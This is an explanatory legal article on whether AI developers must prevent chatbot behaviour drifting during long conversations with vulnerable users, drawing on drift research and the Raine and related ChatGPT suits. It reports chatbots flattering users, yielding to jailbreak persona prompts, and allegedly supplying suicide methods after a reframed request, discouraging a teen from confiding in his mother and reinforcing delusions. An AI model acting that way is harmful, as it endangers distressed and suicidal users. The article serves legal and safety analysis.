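# Whether AI developers have a legal duty to prevent a chatbot's behaviour from worsening during conversations with vulnerable users

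## How a chatbot's behaviour can worsen in a long conversation, and the kinds of legal duty at issue

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT holds conversations using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use chatbots for homework, coding and search, and many also ask them about illness, loneliness or suicide. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued AI companies over deaths and mental breakdowns, and several allege that the chatbot behaved acceptably at first and badly later. It is unsettled whether the law required anyone to prevent that change.

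If this duty exists, it could fall on the developer, which trains the model, or on the operator, which offers the chatbot to the public. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. The dispute matters most for vulnerable users, meaning people at higher risk of harm from bad replies, such as children and people who are suicidal, delusional or in acute distress.

### What in-session drift is, and what it is not

In-session drift is a chatbot's shift away from the behaviour its developer intended, within one conversation or a series of connected ones. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model. A test user asked whether the model was conscious, and the model's early replies were hedged. The user kept pushing and mentioned that family members were worried. By then the model was producing lines such as "You're not losing touch with reality,"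 although its software had not changed.

In a jailbreak, the user sets out to defeat the safeguards, whereas drift can happen without any such plan. Lu and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts that told three models to adopt a villainous character. The models gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% when asked the same kind of question without such a prompt. The researchers distinguish a single jailbreak prompt from slow escalation by the user, and both from a conversation that goes wrong because of its subject. They worry most about the last kind, which exposes people to unsafe replies they never sought. Slow escalation is the difficult case for a lawyer, because a desperate person may push a little further each night without intending to defeat the safeguards.

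Drift also differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. A model that flatters from the first message has not drifted, because its behaviour was no better at the start, and a tester could catch the fault with a single question. But sycophancy and drift can reinforce each other, since a reply that agrees with a slightly darker message encourages the user to send a darker one.

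Finally, a company can change a chatbot by updating the model or its instructions. An update changes the starting point of every new conversation from a date the company chose, and a court can make the company's staff explain the reasons for it. Someone who talks to the same chatbot daily for months may not be able to tell an update from drift within a conversation.

### Why it can happen

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each one from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. This process does not guarantee that the fortieth reply will resemble the first. If the previous thirty messages read like an intimate exchange between two people who trust nobody else, a similar message may be the most likely continuation.

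A language model first learns to continue text, which it can do in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that this second stage "only loosely tethers" a model to that character. They recorded the internal activity of three models playing 275 roles, and found that the main difference between roles ran from assistant-like ones (consultant, reviewer) to fantastical ones (ghost, bard). They call this direction the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI moved them away from it, and emotional disclosure by the user was one of the triggers. The users most likely to cause this shift therefore include those it can harm most. Moving away from the assistant character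 made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them, since some of the other characters were benign.

The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis far better than it predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply, so drift should not be understood as gradual wear. The history of the conversation still matters, because what the user writes depends on what the chatbot wrote earlier, and each influences the other. Drift can also be reversed. In one test, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought a jailbroken model back to refusing a harmful request about half the time.

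A chatbot may also follow a company's written instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. Li and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that a character set out in instructions at the start of a conversation fades within a few turns, as the model gives those instructions less weight.

All of this is evidence for a mechanism, but it is little evidence of how often commercial chatbots drift, because the three models were mid-sized, none was among the most capable of its day, and other AI systems played most of the users.

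### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

In a blog post of 26 August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, which is close to what families allege, ChatGPT responds properly to a user's first mention of suicide by suggesting a hotline, but much later in the exchange it may produce a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. The company said it was strengthening protections for long conversations and researching ways to make them carry over from one conversation to the next.

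The same post listed OpenAI's existing safeguards. The company had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help. Separate programs, called classifiers, scanned replies and blocked those that broke the rules, though they sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. ChatGPT also suggested a break in very long sessions.

The post makes it hard for OpenAI to argue after that date that nobody could have expected safeguards to weaken. But the company wrote "sometimes" and "may", gave no rate, and said only that it had learned this "over time", which leaves open what it knew in 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI has since reported improvement, putting an updated GPT-5 model at over 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*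 (2026) announced further changes to help the chatbot detect risk that builds up gradually.

### The alleged facts of *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the day the blog post appeared. The following allegations come from their court filings. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

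According to Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025), their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork, and then to study for his driving test. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings further. In December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find such thoughts comforting. By January 2025, his parents allege, it was giving him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. In one exchange it withheld information at first, then provided it after he gave a different reason for asking.

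By March Adam was using the chatbot for nearly four hours a day. In March and April he told it about several suicide attempts. His parents allege that it advised him against confiding in his mother and later offered to help him write a farewell note. ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, carried personal details from one conversation into the next, so the months of chats form a connected series of the kind the definition of drift covers.

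In October 2025 the parents amended their claim to put more weight on OpenAI's decisions than on any worsening of the chatbot's behaviour during conversations. In the *First Amended Complaint* they allege that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright, and that the company replaced that rule in May 2024, five days before it launched the GPT-4o model. Under the new instructions, the chatbot was to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". The parents say that in February 2025 OpenAI also moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section that called for extra care. The family's lawyers say the amendment changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME, could raise the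 damages.

The amended claim does not fit easily with a theory of drift. The parents still argue that an ordinary consumer would not expect safety features to "degrade" in normal use. But they also call OpenAI's talk of degradation over long conversations a "distraction", and say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If the chatbot was following its instructions, its behaviour was intended and so does not count as drift.

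The dates also complicate the parents' account. Adam began using the chatbot regularly four months after the May 2024 change, so that change cannot explain why the replies grew worse during his use. The February 2025 revision could explain part of it, but the parents date the first information about methods to January. By their own dates, something besides the updates contributed. It may have been drift, or Adam may have started asking different questions, which the chatbot would have answered badly from the start.

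*Raine* now belongs to a larger group of cases. California's Judicial Council has brought suits from several counties together in San Francisco as JCCP 5431, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to *Case Update*, a notice from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 suits by December 2026. The family in that report alleges a change much like the one in *Raine*. They say their 15-year-old son at first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions, but after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, its replies became those of a dark philosophical mentor. He died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI wrote publicly about long conversations. If the family can prove its account, OpenAI will find it harder to say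 that the risk was unknown.

### Where a legal duty could come from

A person who sues for **negligence** must prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others), the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonably careful company would have done, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. In *Raine*, the harm is beyond dispute and the other three elements are open. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes negligence as one of several familiar tort doctrines that plaintiffs are trying to apply to a novel situation, harm that allegedly results from dangerous conversations with a language model. Some plaintiffs also claim negligent undertaking, as in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*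 (2026). Under this variant, someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with care, even if no law required them to start.

Under **strict product liability**, the plaintiff must show that a defective product caused the harm, but need not show carelessness. According to the Raines' account of California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A maker must also warn of dangers it knew or could have known about. OpenAI responds that these rules do not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service.

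Consumer protection statutes in every state forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim under these statutes compares what a company told the public about its safeguards with how the chatbot behaved. The Raines bring such a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. State attorneys general often enforce these statutes, and they can sue even if no bereaved family has. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and the *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing a statement on the company's page about parental controls.

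Legislatures can also write statutes that impose duties specifically for chatbots. Most of these statutes bind operators, and many cover only companion chatbots, which can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user. A statute can specify a step that a court in a negligence case would have to infer from the standard of reasonable care. Its effect depends on its definitions and on whether it gives injured people a right to sue, known as a private right of action.

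### Designing against drift, monitoring for it, and intervening

"A duty to prevent drift" runs together three obligations that a court or legislature could accept or reject separately.

A duty to *design* against drift concerns choices a company makes before anyone uses the chatbot, including how it trains the model, what instructions it gives the model, whether memory is on by default, and whether it tests long conversations as well as single questions. A company can meet this duty without looking at any user's messages. Product liability law fits this duty most naturally, and the Raines' claim about the refusal rule concerns a duty of this kind.

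A duty to *monitor* would require the company to look for signs of drift, or of danger to the user, during conversations. The Raines allege that OpenAI already did much of this. They say its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April, and that the company could analyse whole conversations for patterns. They also allege that the same technology gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of zero. If these allegations are correct, automated monitoring detected a trend over months but missed the emergency at the end. A monitoring duty would also reduce users' privacy, because a person or a system must examine intimate conversations. If it applied only to companies that chose to monitor, it could discourage them from doing so, since each flagged message becomes evidence of what the company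 knew.

A duty to *intervene* would begin once the company detects trouble, or should have. It might require the chatbot to refuse a request, refer the user to a crisis line, end the conversation or alert another person. The Raines want OpenAI to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They point out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. The instructions they challenge are based on the opposite view, that a chatbot should stay with a person in distress. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A court that imposed a duty to intervene would therefore have to decide what a reasonable intervention is, when the families and the company disagree about what keeps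 a suicidal person safer.

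## The view that negligence and product law already impose the duty

The families suing OpenAI argue that two established rules already cover their cases: people whose conduct endangers others must take reasonable care, and companies that sell products must make them reasonably safe. Most of the argument concerns California law, because the largest group of suits is in San Francisco.

### The general duty of reasonable care

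Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes to others, and it isn't limited to particular industries. When a plaintiff alleges that a company carelessly injured them, the court therefore presumes that the company had a duty of care, and the company has to persuade the judge to make an exception.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American common law that judges in many states rely on, contains a similar rule. Under section 7, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A court may remove or narrow that duty only in exceptional cases, for a reason of principle or policy that applies to a whole class of cases. Death by suicide is plainly physical harm. The rule applies less clearly where a user developed delusions without bodily injury, and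 some of the plaintiffs allege mainly psychological harm.

The plaintiffs also need to show that OpenAI created the danger, because American law rarely requires a bystander to rescue a stranger. They argue that OpenAI trained and ran the model whose replies made a distressed user worse. Their best precedent may be *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered cash to the first listener who found its travelling disc jockey, two teenagers raced to reach him, and another driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability because its broadcasts had created the risk. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), which concerned suits by young users of Instagram, TikTok and similar platforms, the Los Angeles County Superior Court quoted the remark in *Weirum* that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act."

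One weakness in the comparison is that the station's staff chose the words that sent drivers onto the road, while nobody at OpenAI chose what ChatGPT wrote to a particular user. Plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI chose to release a system that generates its own wording and, unlike users, could test it in long conversations before release.

### The *Rowland* factors applied to drift

When a defendant asks for an exception to section 1714, California judges weigh a set of factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland, a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment, had injured his hand on a tap that she knew was cracked and had not mentioned. The court listed these considerations:

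- how foreseeable the harm was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how close the connection is between the defendant's conduct and the injury
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm
- how heavy a burden the duty would put on the defendant, and what it would mean for the community
- whether insurance is available, how common it is and what it costs

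Judges use these factors to decide whether to limit a duty that section 1714 already imposes, so a plaintiff need not win on every one. They apply the factors to a general category of conduct rather than the facts of one case. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a motorist died after hitting a truck whose driver had pulled over beside a freeway for a snack, and the California Supreme Court refused to exempt roadside stops from the duty of care. In a chatbot case, the category would be something like careless design and operation of a chatbot that holds long conversations with distressed people.

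Foreseeability favours the plaintiffs because a judge would ask whether weak safeguards in long conversations are likely enough to injure people like Adam Raine, not whether OpenAI could foresee his death in particular. OpenAI's statement of August 2025 helps the plaintiffs show foreseeability only for later injuries. For earlier deaths, including Adam's, they will need internal records.

The **certainty of injury** is rarely in doubt when someone has died, but the **connection** between conduct and injury is more contested. No doctor, editor or salesperson comes between ChatGPT and the user, and each reply responds to what that user has just written. But OpenAI can point out that the user's own act comes between the last reply and the death.

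OpenAI deserves a good deal of moral blame if staff knew that safeguards weakened and released the model anyway, but little if the drift surprised everyone at the company. Emily Lyons represents the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. She alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" internal safety protocols before launching GPT-4o, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

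The case for a duty to prevent future harm is that a developer can change a model for every user at once, whereas a user may not notice mid-conversation that the replies have changed. OpenAI has also reported improvement in long conversations since August 2025, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But liability could lead companies to cut off anyone who mentions despair, which might leave some of those people worse off.

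The plaintiffs can argue that the **burden** on developers gives the judge little reason to deny the duty altogether. The duty is only to take reasonable care, so a developer that declines a precaution because it is far too burdensome has not breached it. Disputes about particular precautions therefore belong mostly to the question of breach, which a jury decides. The consequences for the community are a harder question, because closer checks on long conversations would take away some of users' privacy.

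Insurance offers the least guidance. A company as large as OpenAI can spread losses across its subscribers, but a small operator that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model may struggle to find affordable cover.

Taken together, the factors give a judge no obvious reason to exempt chatbots as a category, at least where the user died or suffered bodily injury. If the plaintiffs won, developers would have a duty to take reasonable care, which is narrower than a duty to prevent drift. A developer that tested long conversations and fixed the failures it found could show that it had taken reasonable care, even if it missed one.

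### Safeguards that a company chose to install

Under the rule of negligent undertaking, anyone who takes on a protective task must perform it with care. This gives the plaintiffs a duty to rely on regardless of who created the danger. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which California courts follow, applies the rule only to services the provider should recognise as necessary for another person's safety. The injured person must also show either that the careless performance increased the risk or that relying on the service led to the harm. For example, a town may have no obligation to put a lifeguard on its beach, but if it advertises one and families let their children swim, it has a duty not to leave the beach unguarded at the busiest hour.

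Plaintiffs can argue that the crisis safeguards OpenAI described in August 2025 were a protective service, and that because OpenAI did not limit them to the first few messages, it had to run them with care throughout a conversation. The theory suits drift unusually well because the chatbot's good behaviour at the start becomes evidence against the company. ChatGPT's recommendation of a crisis line in December, for example, is evidence that OpenAI had taken on the task it allegedly performed badly the following April.

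The extra requirement is hard to meet because a safeguard that stops working leaves the user roughly where they would have been without it, which alone does not increase the risk. A plaintiff would have to prove something more, such as that the early, careful replies led the user to trust the chatbot and give its later replies more weight, or that the user confided in ChatGPT instead of a person.

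Reliance is also hard to prove. Charbel Habib, the father in the Lebanese family's suit, told The San Francisco Focal, "We felt that our son is totally safe." His statement describes general trust in the chatbot, but a court may want evidence that the family relied on a particular protection. OpenAI can also argue that it undertook only to offer crisis information, which is a smaller task than watching over a user for months.

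In the most relevant California ruling, the Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the negligent undertaking claim against the social media companies but let the ordinary negligence claim continue. The negligent undertaking theory also raises a policy objection, because it exposes a company that installs safeguards to a claim that a company without them would escape. The plaintiffs answer that a company without safeguards would still owe the general duty under section 1714.

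### Two tests for a defective design

California's two tests for a design defect come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader. Plaintiffs can use either or both.

California's standard jury instruction on the consumer expectations test, which the Los Angeles County Superior Court quotes, covers a product "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way." A plaintiff can easily plead worsening behaviour under this test, because a user who sees ChatGPT refuse a dangerous request or suggest a helpline in the first week has no reason to think the same software will answer differently in the tenth. The wording on misuse also helps a plaintiff who pushed against the safeguards. A desperate person who rephrases a question until the chatbot answers may be misusing it, but in a way its maker can foresee.

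*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the consumer expectations test. In a collision, a wheel broke loose and pushed the car's floor inwards, crushing the driver's ankles. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could not decide from everyday experience how safely a car should behave in such a crash, and that they needed expert evidence and a different test. It kept the consumer expectations test for failures that any user can recognise, such as a car that explodes while waiting at a traffic light.

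OpenAI could argue that a language model is more like the wheel assembly in *Soule*, because no ordinary user knows how safely it should respond after a thousand messages. The plaintiffs reply that jurors need to understand what the chatbot wrote, not how it came to write it. The plaintiffs' argument seems better when a chatbot encourages suicide. It is weaker when the alleged fault is subtler, such as agreeing too readily with a strange belief, because people differ about how much a conversational partner should object.

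Under the **risk-benefit** test, the jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. *Barker* also shifted the burden of proof to the maker, who must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury. This could decide a case about drift, because only the company holds the logs and test results that would show how often long conversations go wrong.

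To use the test, a plaintiff must identify which part of the design is at fault. The plaintiffs' petition attached to San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a persistent memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. These features help explain how a conversation becomes long and intimate, but none of them is a change in behaviour. A plaintiff who relies on drift would need to add an allegation linking the design to that change, for example that OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold conversations of any length without making its safeguards last as long.

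The result also depends on which feature the jury weighs. According to the petition, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If the jury weighed everything those people gained from the chatbot against a few dozen deaths and breakdowns, hardly any plaintiff could win. If it weighed only the benefit of one design choice, such as switching memory on by default for a 16-year-old, the benefits and harms would be much closer.

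If product law applies to chatbots, an operator that sells access to another company's model might also be liable for a fault in that model. California imposes strict liability for defective products on businesses throughout the chain of distribution. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court applied it to an online marketplace that had neither made nor designed the defective item.

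### Failure to warn, and duties after release

The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991) that the duty to warn in strict liability extends to any risk that the best scientific knowledge of the time could have revealed. In negligence, the plaintiff must show that a reasonably careful company would have given the warning. When a chatbot's behaviour worsens during a conversation, the missing warning might be a notice to users that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, or a message to parents when a child begins spending hours a day with the chatbot.

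OpenAI may reply that it gave a warning in its August 2025 blog post. That warning came too late for earlier deaths, and for later ones the plaintiffs will say that few teenagers read a company's blog. The plaintiffs must also prove that a proper warning would have made a difference. "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," Charbel Habib told The San Francisco Focal. A jury might well accept that of a cautious 15-year-old. It would be harder to believe of an adult who already thought that only ChatGPT was telling the truth, and a warning to the family might do more good in such a case.

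Most makers lose control of a product when they sell it, so courts have been careful about imposing duties after that point. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability requires a seller to give a later warning only if it knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning people. The seller must also be able to identify and effectively reach the people in danger, and they must be unlikely to know of the risk already. California juries can go further and find a maker negligent for failing to recall or repair a product that it learned was dangerous.

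OpenAI could easily meet most of these conditions. It runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, knows which accounts are active, and can show a notice in the middle of a conversation or withdraw a model overnight. In practice there is no moment of sale after which its responsibility could lessen. These facts make the argument for a continuing duty strong, but OpenAI could also use them in its defence, because a company in daily contact with its customers looks more like the provider of a service than the seller of a product.

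### The coordinated California cases

Judges will consider many of these theories together in JCCP 5431. On 14 November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs petitioned to coordinate their suits with *Raine*. The petition attached to the San Francisco County Superior Court order describes eight cases, of which five involve deaths and three involve people who survived what they call AI-related delusional disorder. All eight concern GPT-4o and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. Each plaintiff claims strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as unfair business practices. The bereaved families also claim wrongful death.

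Four of the families also claim negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness. They rely on the section of California's Penal Code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and one also cites the law of manslaughter. This claim fits drift badly, because if the chatbot moved away from the behaviour OpenAI intended, it is hard to say that OpenAI deliberately encouraged a suicide.

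Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. His order covers 12 cases, as other plaintiffs had filed similar suits by then. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave the number as 13, perhaps because it counted a suit that the plaintiffs had listed but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice. OpenAI supported the petition. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which sues for the estate of Suzanne Adams, the mother whose killing is part of Lyons's case. The order also paused the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over.

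That judge is Ethan Schulman. In August 2026 he appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported, and by then Microsoft was a defendant as well. People have continued to sue in California:

- In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.
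- In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, as Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported.
- In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits for the Habib family and for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. The group expects all three to join JCCP 5431.

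In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted five new private complaints against the company in the week those last three arrived, along with eight from state attorneys general. The coordinated group has now grown to 33 suits, nearly three times its size in the February order.

It appears that Schulman has not yet ruled on whether the complaints state valid claims, or set a trial date. On 1 December 2026 The San Francisco Focal still described whether a chatbot is a product or a service as a central question in the litigation. The growing number of suits therefore shows that many people allege similar harm, not that the legal theories are sound. Those allegations bear on whether later injuries were foreseeable.

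### The federal ruling in the Soelberg case

Lyons's suit is proceeding separately in federal court. Lyons filed it in December 2025 on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his family was spying on him and persuaded him that his mother wanted him dead. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate the same month.

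OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the Lyons case, or pause it until the state case was over. It relied on the 1976 Supreme Court case *Colorado River*, which allows a federal court to defer to a very similar state case in "exceptional" circumstances. On 13 April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one.

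Seeborg's ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty, whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective. But his reasons matter for drift. As Courthouse News reported, he wrote that a design that encourages delusions and violence towards others raises a different question from one that encourages delusions and self-harm. He added that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and OpenAI might have known of one but not the other.

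Other judges may reason the same way. OpenAI's August 2025 statement used the example of a suicidal user, so it is weaker evidence of what the company knew about paranoia. A plaintiff may have to show that OpenAI could foresee the particular way a conversation went wrong, and general evidence that chatbots drift may not be enough. The ruling also means a federal judge could decide how California product law applies to ChatGPT before Schulman does, or could reach a different conclusion.

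### The social media ruling and what it means for chatbots

On 13 October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled on the pleadings in JCCP 5255, the coordinated suits by young people who say that social media addicted them and damaged their mental health. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. Kuhl let the negligence claim go ahead and dismissed the product liability claims. Her ruling does not bind Schulman, but he will be deciding many of the same questions.

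| Claim | Result in JCCP 5255 | Place in the ChatGPT suits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design and for failure to warn | Failed | In all of the first eight |
| Negligent design and negligent failure to warn | Failed, because the plaintiffs pleaded them as product claims | In all of the first eight |
| General negligence | Survived | Not listed separately for the first eight |
| Negligent undertaking | Failed | In the Lines suit |
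| Negligence per se | Failed | In four of the first eight |

Kuhl began by explaining that courts created strict product liability to help people who had bought mass-produced goods from a shop, had no dealings with the manufacturer and could not easily prove what had gone wrong in the factory. But Instagram users deal directly with the company that runs it and each see something different, and the same is true of ChatGPT users.

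Kuhl also thought that the two design-defect tests "proceed from the premise that a product is a static thing." Everyone expects a lawnmower to cut grass, but a grandmother, a business and a teenager expect different things from a social network, and the experience of each changes as the software responds to what they do. This creates a problem for plaintiffs who rely on drift, because a chatbot's behaviour also changes with the user's messages. The stronger their evidence of drift, the more ChatGPT resembles the kind of product Kuhl thought a jury could not assess under product law. The plaintiffs can reply that people who want very different things from a chatbot still share a minimum expectation that it will not help them die.

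Kuhl also wrote that strict liability suits defects that a maker did not anticipate, whereas the social media plaintiffs complained of things the companies had built on purpose, which were "not 'bugs'" but "'features'". Drift is by definition a bug, so a plaintiff who complains that the safeguards failed has a stronger case for applying product law on this point than one who complains that OpenAI told ChatGPT to keep talking. The Raines' amended complaint emphasises deliberate decisions, which makes it closer to the cases that Kuhl assigned to negligence law.

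The families suing OpenAI can use a precedent that Kuhl distinguished in the social media cases. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), a California appeals court applied strict liability to a printed navigation chart that left out the highest ground near an airport. Kuhl reasoned that the social media plaintiffs could not rely on it because they had to avoid complaining about the content of posts, for which Section 230 protects the platforms. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, so the families can challenge them directly. But those replies vary from one conversation to the next, whereas the chart had the same error for every pilot who bought it. Other judges have been more willing to apply product law to software, including the federal judge in Florida who let product claims continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025.

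If Schulman agrees with Kuhl, the outcome will depend largely on how the plaintiffs have framed their negligence claims. Kuhl dismissed the claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn along with the two strict liability claims, because the plaintiffs had tied all four to the idea of a defective product. The petition for coordination describes the negligence claims in the first eight ChatGPT suits the same way. Those plaintiffs might have to amend their complaints to allege careless conduct more generally, which courts usually allow. Kuhl left open whether a claim for negligent failure to warn could succeed outside product law, since neither side had argued the point. The larger loss for the families would be *Barker*'s reversed burden of proof, because they would have to prove that OpenAI behaved unreasonably while OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

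Negligence claims also have limits. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. The districts were not the injured users, so the decision is a greater threat to plaintiffs harmed indirectly by a chatbot than to someone who talked to it. The young users' own claims have gone much further. By September 2026 the teenagers and the companies were preparing for another round of test trials and, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*, were arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Families who get a negligence claim against OpenAI to trial can expect the same dispute over other problems in the user's life.

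## The view that a chatbot's replies are protected speech or a service, and not a defective product

Chatbot companies respond that the alleged harm to these users came from words. They compare these suits to older ones that blamed songs, films and games for suicide or violence, most of which failed. They say a family's complaint is still about words, even if it calls the chatbot a defective product.

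The defence rests mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the American government's power to restrict speech. It also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that makes someone pay damages for their words is using the government's power. A family could therefore lose even after proving that a company's carelessness caused a death.

### The older cases about songs, films and games

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented or famous characters. In January 2025 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a mother's suit over her son's suicide. In its motion, quoted in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), the company argued that the First Amendment bars tort claims over harmful speech even when a listener has died by suicide. It also argued that product liability law does not cover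 services or "intangible content and ideas".

This view had good precedents in three suits that federal judges rejected. In *Watters v. TSR* (1989), a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother blamed the video game Mortal Kombat after another child stabbed her son. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of pupils killed in a school shooting sued the makers of games, a film and websites that the gunman had used. The appeals court in *James* reasoned that an idea is not a product, even if the physical object that carries it can be.

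The hardest precedent for the families in San Francisco is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne records. But the court distinguished *Weirum*, the radio contest case, because Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and was not interacting with any particular listener. A chatbot company cannot easily use that reasoning, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT answers each user individually, within seconds.

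Defenders of the older rule worry about what juries would do without it. Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticizes teenage suicide. He doesn't want a jury deciding whether that was reasonable, since only "a tiny fraction of the audience" acts on such a work. Likewise, a company that had to pay whenever a chatbot conversation about death went badly might stop its chatbot from discussing grief, assisted dying or the end of *Anna Karenina* with anyone.

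Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, adds that users have a right to receive information. She told Bloomberg Government that if chatbot replies had no constitutional protection, a government could forbid chatbots to recognise interracial marriage or more than two genders. This is a strong reason to give chatbot replies some First Amendment protection, but it doesn't settle an injury suit, because the law already penalises some speech, including fraud, threats and defamation.

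How far that allows the families to sue is disputed. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that if the replies are protected, most claims will fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent unlawful action. A plaintiff who relies on drift could hardly prove this, because nobody at the company intended the reply.

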